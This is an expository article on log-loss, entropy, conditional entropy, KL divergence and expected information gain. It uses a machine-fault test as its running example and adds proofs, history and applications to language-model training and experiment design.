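# Expected log-loss, residual entropy and information gain as a measure of learning

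## Forecasts, surprise and entropy

Log-loss scores probabilistic forecasts. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a confident forecast receives a small penalty if it is right and a large one if it is wrong. Entropy is the average penalty of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. This average is higher when the outcome is less predictable, so entropy serves as a measure of uncertainty. Useful evidence lowers the average penalty, and the expected reduction is the information gain.

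Statisticians use information gain to choose between experiments, and some philosophers use it to measure how much an inquirer learns. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) lists many other uses, including uses in genetics, ecology and the building of decision trees, where a program repeatedly picks the feature of the data that most reduces uncertainty about the answer.

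### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

All this rests on the idea that belief comes in degrees. An engineer may be nearly sure that a machine has power but only fairly confident that it will run all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these degrees of belief credences, and Bayesian epistemologists study the norms that govern them. They hold that an ideally rational person's credences lie between 0 and 1 and obey the laws of probability.

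Measuring uncertainty requires a partition, which is a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. For the condition of a machine, "faulty" and "sound" form a partition. The probabilities over a partition add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer means lowering the probability of at least one other. The choice of partition depends on what the answer will be used for. A mechanic ordering a spare part would want a longer list, with an entry for each component that might have failed, and the uncertainty over that list would be a different number.

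Suppose that one machine in five of a certain make is faulty. An engineer who knows only this gives probability 0.2 to "faulty" and 0.8 to "sound". These are the prior probabilities, the ones that the engineer holds before looking at the evidence. The engineer then runs a test. It comes out positive, showing "fault", for 90% of faulty machines, but also for 10% of sound ones. Multiplying these rates by the priors gives the probability of each combination:

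| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Sound | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

So the test comes out positive with probability 0.26. Of that 0.26, faulty machines account for 0.18, and the probability of a fault after a positive result is 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. After a negative result it is 0.02/0.74, or 0.027. These are the posterior probabilities. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

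P(faulty | positive) = P(faulty) × P(positive | faulty) / P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) also gives an odds version, which is quicker to work out in one's head. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 4. A positive result is nine times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 4, or a probability of 9/13. A negative result divides the odds by nine, giving 1 to 36, or a probability of 1/37.

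A positive result from a test that is right nine times in ten leaves the engineer less than 70% sure of a fault because sound machines are four times as common as faulty ones. Even a low rate of false alarms among them produces a good share of all the positives. The effect is stronger for rarer conditions. In a drug-testing example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and the test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A positive result raises the probability of use to only 0.227.

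Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, but it takes a further claim about rationality to conclude that the engineer should adopt 0.692 as a credence after a positive result. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states this claim as the Simple Principle of Conditionalization: a person who becomes certain of some evidence, and learns nothing else, should replace each prior probability with the probability conditional on that evidence. Under this rule a credence of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, so no test result can persuade an engineer who has completely ruled out a fault.

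### The logarithmic penalty

We can score these forecasts by their log-loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turns out to be true. Lower is better. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3, so each halving adds a bit. The loss is 0 if the forecaster was certain of the true answer and infinite if they were certain of a false one, because they then gave the true answer probability 0. An infinite loss is harsh, but it fits the fact that someone who follows Bayes' rule can never recover from that mistake.

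The same change in probability affects log-loss much more when the probability is low. Raising the probability assigned to the true outcome from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss by about 0.14 bits, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 3.32 bits. Information theorists also call −log₂ p the surprisal of an outcome, because it is large when the forecaster thought the outcome improbable.

*Information scoring*, an introduction for non-specialists, describes a party game in which the host draws one of twelve names from a hat. Three of the names belong to Canadian men, and the question is whether the winner is one of them. Suppose the answer is yes. A guest who has heard nothing gives that answer a probability of 3/12, for a loss of 2 bits. If the host tells the guest that the winner is a man, six names remain, so the probability rises to 3/6 and the loss falls to 1 bit. If the guest also learns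 that the winner is not Frank, one of the three American men, the probability rises to 3/5 and the loss falls to about 0.74 bits. A guest who is told that the winner is a Canadian man has a loss of zero.

Logarithmic loss is convenient because losses add where probabilities multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1/2 to rain on Monday and, after it rains, gives 1/4 to rain on Tuesday. If it rains again, the losses are 1 bit and 2 bits, for a total of 3. The two forecasts together imply a probability of 1/8 for two wet days in a row, and a single forecast of 1/8 also has a loss of 3 bits. The total is therefore the same whether the forecaster predicts the days one at a time or together. This holds even if Tuesday's weather depends on Monday's, because the second forecast already takes Monday's weather into account. Many other penalties, such as 1 − p, also rise as the probability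 given to the true outcome falls, but they don't add in this way. With a penalty of 1 − p, the separate days total 1.25, while the pair gives 0.875.

Claude Shannon gave similar reasons for measuring information on a logarithmic scale in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Adding one relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, which adds exactly 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. The logarithm also matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible patterns on two cards is the square of the number on one. Shannon credited J. W. Tukey with the word "bit", a contraction of "binary digit". These reasons make the logarithm convenient, but they do not yet show that it is the right penalty, and some people defend other scoring rules.

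### Entropy and conditional entropy

A single loss depends partly on luck. A forecaster may give 0.9 to heads, quite correctly, and see tails. The average over what might happen is a better guide to how hard the question is, and for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities this average is the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the unknown answer, the sum is over all answers in the partition, and an answer with probability 0 adds nothing.

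A forecaster who gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit whichever way it lands, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecaster who reports 0.9 for heads loses 0.152 bits on heads and 3.322 bits on tails, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss. About 70% of that average comes from the rare tails. The average loss equals the entropy only when the forecast uses the true probabilities. Someone who mistakes a fair coin for the biased one and reports 0.9 for heads loses 1.74 bits per toss on average.

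Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains entropy with a game in which one player draws a card and the other, before seeing it, assigns a probability to each suit and is scored by log-loss. Entropy is the lowest average loss that a player who knows what is in the deck can achieve. When the four suits are equally common, it is 2 bits. If all the black cards are removed, a player who knows this can lower the average loss to 1 bit.

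Shannon listed several properties that make entropy a reasonable measure of uncertainty. It is zero only when one answer is certain. For n possible answers, it is largest when all are equally probable, and then equals log₂ n. Any change that brings two unequal probabilities closer together raises it. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A to E at random. If the letters are equally frequent, the entropy is 2.32 bits per letter. If their frequencies are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 2.12 bits, because the uneven frequencies make the next letter slightly easier to predict.

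Evidence changes the forecaster's probabilities and therefore their entropy. Suppose a witness sees the coin land and reports the result correctly 90% of the time, whichever side is up. With the fair coin, either report leaves the forecaster with a probability of 0.9 on the reported side and an entropy of 0.469 bits. With the biased coin, the effect depends on the report. The witness says "heads" 82% of the time, which raises the probability of heads to 0.988 and leaves an entropy of 0.095 bits. The witness says "tails" the other 18% of the time, which exactly offsets the coin's bias and leaves the forecaster at even odds, with an entropy of 1 bit. The expected entropy after the report is therefore 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits.

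This weighted average is the conditional entropy, or residual entropy, of X given Y, where Y is whatever the evidence turns out to be:

H(X|Y) = Σ P(y) H(X | Y = y)

Shannon defined it this way and described it as the average uncertainty that remains about one thing when we know another. The figure of 0.258 bits is an average over the witness's possible reports. A forecaster who has heard "heads" has 0.095 bits of uncertainty left, and one who has heard "tails" has 1 bit. The average describes the witness as a source of evidence, and the forecaster can calculate it before the witness speaks.

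### Origins

Shannon studied the engineering of telegraphs, telephones and television. Such systems have to carry any message from a set of possible ones, so Shannon called the "semantic aspects of communication" "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He introduced entropy to measure how much choice there is in a source of messages. His theory did not address forecasting, but the statistician I. J. Good made that connection a few years later in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The paper suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned its link with information theory. Jiao and colleagues trace the use of log-loss in statistics back to this paper.

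Dennis Lindley, another British statistician, applied Shannon's measure to scientific experiments in 1956. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) explain in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that Lindley treated the unknown quantity as a signal and the data as the output of a noisy channel, so that the information in an experiment is the information the channel carries. He was interested in experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

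This use of entropy is far from telegraphy, and it raises two questions. The first is mathematical. The engineer who has seen the test result can report any probability of a fault, so why is the lowest average loss that any reporting policy can achieve an entropy, and why H(X|Y) in particular? The second is whether lowering entropy is the same as learning. People sometimes become more certain of things that are false, and an inquirer cannot set aside the meaning and truth of messages as Shannon could.

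## Why the true posterior has the lowest expected log-loss

After a positive test result, the posterior probability of a fault is 9/13, or 0.692, but the engineer could report a higher number, such as 0.9. If the machine is faulty, the log-loss is 0.152 bits for a report of 0.9 and 0.531 bits for a report of 0.692. If the machine is sound, the losses are 3.322 bits and 1.700 bits. Weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two cases, 9/13 and 4/13, the expected loss is 1.127 bits for the report of 0.9 and 0.890 bits for the posterior.

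No report can bring the expected loss below 0.890 bits, the entropy of the posterior. After a negative result, the minimum is again the entropy of the posterior, but its value is different. A forecaster who always reports the posterior therefore has an expected loss of H(X|Y), the lowest of any policy. To prove this, we split the expected loss into a part that the forecaster cannot change and a part that cannot be negative, then average over the possible observations.

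### Entropy plus divergence

Fix one observation y that has a positive probability. Let p(x) stand for P(x|y), the posterior probability of answer x, and let q(x) stand for the probability that the forecaster reports for it. The expected loss after seeing y is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Information theorists call this the cross-entropy of p and q. The posterior p supplies the weights in the average, while the report q determines the losses. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(x) inside the sum gives

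L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is the entropy of p, or H(p) for short. The forecaster has no influence on it, because q does not appear in it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p||q), which is the extra expected loss from reporting q when the probabilities are p. In short:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p||q)

So far this is only algebra. It holds for any two distributions over a finite partition, whether or not p came from Bayes' rule.

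Zero probabilities need two conventions. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) adopts the same ones. If p(x) = 0, the term for x counts as zero, even if q(x) = 0 too, which is consistent with t log₂ t tending to zero as t does. If p(x) is positive but q(x) = 0, the expected loss and the divergence are both infinite. An engineer who reports a zero probability of a fault after a negative result would have zero loss in 36 cases out of 37, but infinite loss in the other, so the expected loss is infinite.

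Swapping p and q changes the added loss. An overconfident report of 0.9 for heads on a fair coin adds 0.74 bits per toss to the expected loss, while an underconfident report of 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time adds 0.53 bits. Because of this asymmetry, statisticians call the measure a divergence rather than a distance.

According to Strimmer Lab's lecture notes *Relative entropy*, Ludwig Boltzmann found the Kullback-Leibler divergence (with the opposite sign) in physics in 1878, and Kullback and Leibler formally introduced it to statistics in 1951. Good credited Alan Turing with its first statistical use, in codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. Some older texts call the divergence "cross-entropy", so the meaning of that term depends on the text.

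### Gibbs' inequality

It remains to show that D(p||q) is never negative. This is Gibbs' inequality, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, and it follows from a simple fact about natural logarithms:

ln t ≤ t − 1 for every t > 0, with equality only at t = 1

This holds because the gap t − 1 − ln t has slope 1 − 1/t, which is negative when t is below 1 and positive when t is above 1. The gap is therefore smallest at t = 1, where it equals zero.

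Now put t = q(x)/p(x) for each answer that has p(x) > 0, and let every sum run over those answers only. If q(x) = 0 for any of them, the divergence is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, changing from base 2 to natural logarithms multiplies the divergence by ln 2, a positive constant, and

−ln 2 × D(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]

≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1]

= Σ q(x) − Σ p(x)

≤ 1 − 1 = 0

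The second line applies the fact about logarithms to each term. The last line follows because the p(x) in the sum add up to exactly 1 and the q(x) add up to 1 or less. The q(x) may add up to less than 1 because the forecaster may have put some probability on answers that p rules out.

The divergence is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. The first is an equality only if q(x) = p(x) for every answer x with p(x) > 0. These probabilities sum to 1, so q must assign 0 to all other answers, and q and p agree everywhere. Any report other than p therefore has a strictly higher expected loss, which makes log-loss a strictly proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, cite Good's 1952 paper for this property of the logarithm. They credit McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general concept, which many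 other scoring rules also satisfy.

The proof assumes little about the reported probabilities except that they add up to no more than 1. Without this limit, a forecaster could assign probability 1 to both "faulty" and "sound" and always get a log-loss of zero.

With only two answers, calculus gives the same result. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* differentiates the expected score with respect to q and finds that the slope is zero only where q = p. Since the curve is flat there, small errors add little to the expected loss. After a positive result, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.692 adds only 0.006 bits, while reporting 0.99 adds 1.16 bits.

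### Averaging over the evidence

The forecaster does not know in advance what the evidence will be. Write p_y for the posterior after observation y and q_y for the report that the forecaster would make after it. Weighting each observation by its probability gives the expected loss of the whole policy:

Expected loss = Σ P(y) H(p_y) + Σ P(y) D(p_y||q_y)

= H(X|Y) + average divergence

The first sum is the conditional entropy, by definition. The second is an average of terms that are never negative, and it is zero if the forecaster reports the posterior after every observation that can occur. Reports that would follow an observation with probability zero don't affect the average.

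The posteriors p_y must follow by Bayes' rule from the same joint distribution of X and Y that gives the weights P(y), because the average runs over pairs of a machine's condition and a test result. The forecaster must also be free to choose a separate report for each observation, so that we can minimise the total by minimising each term on its own.

Finally, the report must not use any information about X beyond Y. An engineer who also knows the machine's age could achieve an expected loss below H(X|Y), but the age should then be included in Y. Tossing a coin to choose between two reports does not get around the bound, because each report has an expected loss of at least H(p_y), and so the average of the two losses is also at least H(p_y).

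The bound is also useful outside forecasting. Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, studied separate sensors that send compressed messages to a receiver, which reports probabilities for the original signal. They showed by the same steps that the receiver's expected log-loss is at least the conditional entropy of the signal given the messages, however the sensors compress them. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, use the theorem as a definition, so that conditional entropy for any loss function is the lowest expected loss that a decision rule based on the evidence can achieve. With log-loss this gives Shannon's conditional entropy, and with squared error it gives the average remaining variance.

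### The cost of ignoring the base rate

The engineer's posterior has an entropy of 0.890 bits after a positive result and 0.179 bits after a negative one. Positive results have probability 0.26 and negative ones 0.74, so

H(X|Y) = 0.26 × 0.890 + 0.74 × 0.179 = 0.364 bits

A colleague might reason that the test is right nine times in ten, and so report a 0.9 probability of a fault after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. This ignores that only one machine in five is faulty. The colleague's log-loss is 0.152 bits when the test is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong. Since the test is right for 90% of machines, the expected loss is 0.469 bits, which is 0.105 bits more than the engineer's.

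According to the theorem, this excess should equal the average divergence of the colleague's reports from the posterior. After a positive result the divergence is

0.692 × log₂(0.692/0.9) + 0.308 × log₂(0.308/0.1) = 0.237 bits

The same calculation gives 0.058 bits after a negative result. The table sets out the whole account, with each figure rounded separately.

| Test result | Probability | Entropy of posterior | Divergence | Colleague's expected loss |
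|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.26 | 0.890 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Negative | 0.74 | 0.179 | 0.058 | 0.238 |
| Average | | 0.364 | 0.105 | 0.469 |

Positive results account for about 59% of the excess, although they make up only 26% of the tests. The base rate matters most in these cases because it lowers the probability of a fault from 0.9 to 0.692. After a negative result the colleague is too cautious, and reports a 0.1 probability of a fault when the true probability is below 0.03.

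The engineer has the lower average loss over all machines, but the colleague does better on every faulty machine, because the colleague gives "faulty" a higher probability after either test result. The average loss on faulty machines is 0.469 bits for the colleague and 0.998 for the engineer. On sound machines it is 0.469 for the colleague and 0.206 for the engineer. The engineer's overall average is lower because sound machines are four times as common. If more than about a third of the machines were faulty, the colleague's reports would have the lower average loss.

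### Two meanings of "true posterior"

The proof holds whether the probabilities p are the forecaster's own degrees of belief or the frequencies with which events actually happen. Waghmare and Ziegel use both interpretations, which lead to different conclusions. The distribution that minimises the expected score is what the forecaster believes when they discuss forecasters, and the distribution that generates the data when they discuss statistical estimation.

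Suppose first that p stands for the forecaster's beliefs. The expected loss is then the loss that the forecaster expects, and they minimise it by reporting exactly what they believe. Good's scheme to encourage accurate probability estimates needed this property, which holds even if the beliefs are foolish.

It also means that the theorem cannot settle the dispute between the engineer and the colleague. Bayes' rule gives reports of 0.9 and 0.1 to someone who starts with even odds of a fault. If the colleague believes those odds, then after a positive result the colleague calculates an expected loss of 0.469 bits for a report of 0.9 and 0.648 bits for the engineer's report of 0.692. Each expects their own report to have the lower loss, and both have applied the theorem correctly.

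To show that the engineer really does better, we need facts about machines as well as coherent beliefs. Let p stand for frequencies, so that one machine in five is faulty and the test has the error rates that the engineer supposes. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes an expected score as the limit that an average score approaches as we keep drawing outcomes and scoring the forecast against them. Over 10,000 machines, the engineer would lose about 3,640 bits in total and the colleague about 4,690. This claim about performance holds only if the frequencies remain stable, the run is long enough for luck to even out, and the engineer's probabilities match the frequencies.

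The two readings also give H(X|Y) different meanings. For someone with a given set of beliefs, it is a prediction of their own average loss, which can be badly wrong. A forecaster who starts with even odds and thinks the test is right 99% of the time will report 0.99 or 0.01 and expect to lose an average of 0.081 bits per machine. The actual average would be 0.677 bits, because the test is wrong ten times as often as the forecaster thinks.

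Comparing expected losses with actual ones is therefore a useful check on overconfidence, but it can miss errors. The colleague who ignores the base rate would pass, because that colleague expects to lose 0.469 bits per machine and the actual average is also 0.469. The error shows up only when we average the actual losses separately for each test result, which gives 1.127 bits after positives and 0.238 after negatives.

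A stricter test is calibration, which requires that events given a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster reports. The colleague fails this test because only 69% of the machines reported at 0.9 are faulty. But even a calibrated forecaster can have a much higher expected log-loss than the posterior. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the example of two equally common groups. An event happens to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and a forecaster who can see the groups reports 0.5 for everyone. These reports are calibrated, since the event happens to half of people overall. Their expected log-loss is 1 bit, compared with 0.469 bits for a forecaster who used the groups.

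Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use this point to divide a forecaster's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from reports that do not match the frequencies, and relabelling the reports can remove it. Changing the colleague's 0.9 to 0.692 and 0.1 to 0.027 removes all of the excess. The second comes from evidence that the forecaster had but did not use. Relabelling cannot remove this part, because the forecaster gave the same number to cases that the evidence could have helped to distinguish.

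*Classifier Calibration* (2021) surveys methods for correcting the probabilities that classification programs produce. In one worked example, about 26% of a program's expected log-loss comes from miscalibration and another 17% from information that its scores discard. The other 57% would remain even with the best possible forecast from the same data.

### Irreducible relative to the evidence

Statisticians often call that last portion irreducible loss, though it is irreducible only for a fixed body of evidence. A forecaster who sees one test result cannot get an expected loss below 0.364 bits, however they process the result, but more or better evidence can lower that minimum.

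Suppose that the engineer runs the test a second time, and that the errors of the two tests are independent given the machine's condition. Two positives raise the probability of a fault to 0.953. Two negatives lower it to 0.003. If the results disagree, they cancel out and the probability returns to 0.2. These three cases have probabilities 0.17, 0.65 and 0.18, and the residual entropy is

0.17 × 0.274 + 0.65 × 0.030 + 0.18 × 0.722 = 0.196 bits

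Almost half of the "irreducible" 0.364 bits is gone. If the engineer takes the machine apart and finds out for certain whether it is faulty, the residual entropy is zero. More generally, *Classifier Calibration* states that irreducible loss is zero only when the evidence determines the answer in every case.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the split can be repeated for any sequence of growing bodies of evidence. Applied to the colleague who sees one result and ignores the base rate, it gives

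0.469 = 0.105 + 0.168 + 0.196

The first term is the extra expected loss from misusing the one result. The second is how much the best forecaster's expected loss would fall if they also saw a second result. The third is the expected loss that would remain with both results. Someone with only one result would call the sum of the last two terms irreducible, but after seeing the second result they would call only the third irreducible.

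Whether enough evidence could reduce the expected log-loss to zero depends on the subject. The machine is already either faulty or sound, so a thorough enough inspection can settle the question. A future event may be a matter of objective chance, so that even complete knowledge of the present would leave its probability between 0 and 1. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado allow for this by adding a further level of evidence, the full state of the world, and call the entropy that remains given that state intrinsic noise. The theorem applies with or without such chance. It quantifies the uncertainty that remains given Y, but it can't be used to tell whether that uncertainty is due to objective chance or only to the limits of the evidence.

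The same split applies to training language models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and is trained to lower its average log-loss on real text. Here p is how often each token follows a given passage, and q is the model's probabilities. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that the expected loss is the entropy of p plus the divergence of q from p, so training can reduce only the divergence. Nobody knows the true frequencies, so researchers estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte of text when models can see 512 bytes of context. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte.

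This floor also depends on the evidence, which here is the preceding text. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) had four language models predict what came next after progressively longer stretches of books and scientific documents. The average loss kept falling at every length, up to hundreds of thousands of bytes, with no sign of levelling off. They also compared the models' actual losses with the losses implied by the models' own probabilities. The actual losses were at most 4% higher, whether the models had seen sixteen tokens or a hundred kilobytes. Lufkin and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to reduced uncertainty rather than growing overconfidence, but they caution that agreement between these averages does not show that the models' probabilities match the real frequencies. The colleague who ignores the base rate is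 an example of this.

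## Information gain as the expected fall in log-loss

Before running the test, the engineer does best to report the prior, a 0.2 probability of a fault, and has an expected log-loss of 0.722 bits per machine. With one test result, the lowest expected loss is 0.364 bits. The difference, 0.358 bits, is the test's expected information gain:

Expected information gain = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Information theorists call the same quantity the mutual information of X and Y, written I(X;Y), where X is the machine's condition and Y is the test result. On average, one run of the test removes about half of the engineer's uncertainty.

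The definition compares the best forecast without the evidence to the best forecast with it, so someone who misuses the evidence gains less. The colleague who ignores the base rate has an expected log-loss only 0.253 bits lower than someone who skips the test and always reports 0.2. The gain is an average over results, so a particular result can still raise the entropy, as a positive does here.

### Never negative, and zero only for irrelevant evidence

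Imagine an engineer who runs the test but ignores it and always reports the prior. This engineer's expected loss is H(X). The expected loss of any policy is H(X|Y) plus the average divergence of its reports from the posteriors, so

H(X) = H(X|Y) + Σ P(y) D(p_y||prior)

The gain is therefore the average KL divergence between posterior and prior. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and zero only if every possible result leaves the probabilities unchanged. A broken tester that lights up for 26% of machines, whether faulty or sound, gives no gain. The gain is positive if the tester lights up even slightly more often for faulty machines than for sound ones.

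Some other measures of usefulness assign no value to weak evidence. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* defines the expected information in an observation as the expected rise in some chosen utility. In one of his examples, a person scores a point for naming the right answer. Suppose only one machine in twenty is faulty. A positive result then raises the probability of a fault to only 0.32, so the engineer answers "sound" whatever the result, and the test does not improve the expected score even though its information gain is 0.115 bits.

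### Symmetry

Written out in full, the gain is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [P(x|y)/P(x)]

By the definition of conditional probability, the ratio in brackets equals P(x,y)/[P(x)P(y)], which stays the same when X and Y change places. The result therefore teaches as much about the condition, on average, as the condition would teach about the result:

H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the fault test, the right-hand side starts with the entropy of a result that is positive 26% of the time, which is 0.827 bits. Someone who knew the machine's condition would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the result, because the test errs one time in ten. The difference is again 0.358 bits. Squared error doesn't have this symmetry. Learning the result lowers the expected squared error in predicting the condition by 0.085, while learning the condition lowers the expected squared error in predicting the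 result by 0.102.

Symmetry also limits the expected gain from an observation to at most H(Y), so the answer to a yes-or-no question cannot have an expected gain above 1 bit. The total expected loss of separate forecasts can fall by more than this, because the total can include the same uncertainty twice. Chernowitz (2026) gives an example in *Leveraged Learning*. A learner wants to know a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, and already knows that the two outputs differ. Each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so separate forecasts of the two have a total expected loss of 2 bits. One answer settles both outputs and removes all 2 bits, although the uncertainty about the whole rule was only 1 bit.

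### Successive gains add

If the engineer tests a machine twice, the total gain splits into the gain from the first result and the further gain from the second:

H(X) − H(X|Y₁,Y₂) = [H(X) − H(X|Y₁)] + [H(X|Y₁) − H(X|Y₁,Y₂)]

This is the chain rule for mutual information, I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁). The last term is the expected gain from the second result for someone who already has the first. With two runs whose errors are independent given the machine's condition, the total is 0.358 + 0.168 = 0.526 bits.

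The last term cannot be negative either. The engineer starts the second run with the posterior from the first, and the proof that gains are never negative holds for any starting probabilities. Expected entropy therefore never rises as observations accumulate. In the fault test, it falls from 0.722 bits at the start to 0.364, 0.196 and 0.108 bits after one, two and three runs.

The second run's expected gain of 0.168 bits is an average over the two possible results of the first run. The expected gain is 0.462 bits after a positive result, which is more than the first run's, but only 0.065 bits after a negative one. An engineer who retests only the positives therefore does 26% of the retesting and gets 71% of the expected gain.

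Each run of the fault test gives less information than the one before, averaged over earlier results. Ebrahimi and colleagues list this as a general property of observations that are independent given the unknown. Without that independence, a later observation can give more information than an earlier one. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the question is whether they match. Seeing one coin gives no information, since the chance of a match is still one half, but then seeing the other gives a full bit.

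Additivity makes gains easy to track, but it isn't unique to the logarithm. DeGroot proved that expected gains add in the same way for every measure that fits his definition, and cited Lindley's 1956 paper as an example of the opposite claim.

### Processing cannot add information

Suppose a clerk copies each test result into a log and gets one entry in ten wrong, at random. Someone who sees only the log has an expected gain of 0.211 bits about the machine instead of 0.358 bits. No way of processing the result could raise the expected gain above 0.358 bits.

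To prove this, let Z be anything that someone produces from Y, perhaps with added randomness, without further access to X. The chain rule splits the gain from Y and Z together in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is not negative, so I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z), which is called the data-processing inequality.

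The two sides are equal when Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X. After two runs of the fault test, the number of positives is as informative as the full list of results, because both runs have the same error rates. Cruder summaries can lose much of the information. If a workshop records only whether at least one of the two runs was positive, the expected gain is 0.357 bits, slightly less than from a single run.

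### Lindley's proposal

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed this quantity for comparing experiments meant to gain knowledge. According to *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), he treated negative entropy as the amount of information in a distribution. The information an experiment provides is then the expected rise in that amount from prior to posterior.

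Information gain depends on what the experimenter already believes. Suppose one test never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of faults, while another catches every fault but flags 40% of sound machines. If the experimenter believes that one machine in five is faulty, the first test yields an expected gain of 0.335 bits and the second 0.222. If the experimenter believes that four in five are faulty, the figures swap.

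For some pairs of experiments, the ranking is the same under every prior. Lindley compared some pairs in this way and contrasted the method with that of the statistician David Blackwell. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, explains that Blackwell's ordering counts one experiment as at least as informative as another if its result, plus some randomness, is enough to simulate the other's result without knowing the truth. The fault test therefore ranks above the clerk's log, since anyone with the real results could add the same copying errors. By the data-processing inequality, the fault test also has at least as large an expected gain under every prior. Ginebra requires every valid measure of information to respect this ordering. But the ordering does not rank the two tests in the last paragraph, because neither can simulate the other. Lindley's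 measure ranks such pairs too, but it requires a prior.

A rival tradition judged experiments by how much they improve decisions. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) traces it to Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility and to Raiffa and Schlaifer, who studied an inspector deciding whether to accept a batch of manufactured items after checking a sample. The paper also notes that Lindley first offered information gain as a criterion for evaluating designs, not as a utility in a formal decision problem. But Ebrahimi and colleagues credit José Bernardo with showing in 1979 that Lindley's measure is an expected utility when the decision is which probabilities to report and the payoff is logarithmic. DeGroot concluded that choosing a measure of information amounts to choosing a utility function, even if the measure seems to depend only on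 probabilities.

### Choosing the next question

To apply the proposal, an experimenter calculates the expected gain of each available experiment and runs the one with the largest gain. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a simple case. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1024, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. If all the numbers are equally probable, the entropy is 10 bits.

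If the guesser asks whether the number is above 512, either answer leaves 512 candidates, for a gain of exactly 1 bit. Asking whether it is above 256 is riskier. A "no" leaves only 256 candidates and gains 2 bits, but it has a probability of 1/4. A "yes" leaves 768 and gains only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The expected gain is

1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits

The difference affects the length of the game. A guesser who always halves the candidates needs exactly ten questions. One who opens with 256 and then plays as well as possible needs nine in total if the first answer is "no", but averages 10.25 over all games. No strategy can average fewer than ten, because the guesser has 10 bits to gain and each answer has an expected gain of at most 1 bit.

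In this game the number determines the answer, so H(Y|X) is zero and the expected gain is the entropy of the answer. The best question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The same rule applies whenever all the available experiments are equally noisy, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes this rule as a special case of maximising information gain.

When the noise varies, the rule can fail badly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, with illustrative figures, from a guessing game about famous people. The guesser knows that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century. Whether he is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits would remain if the guesser knew who he was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits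 would remain even if the guesser knew who he was, so the answer would reveal almost nothing about his identity.

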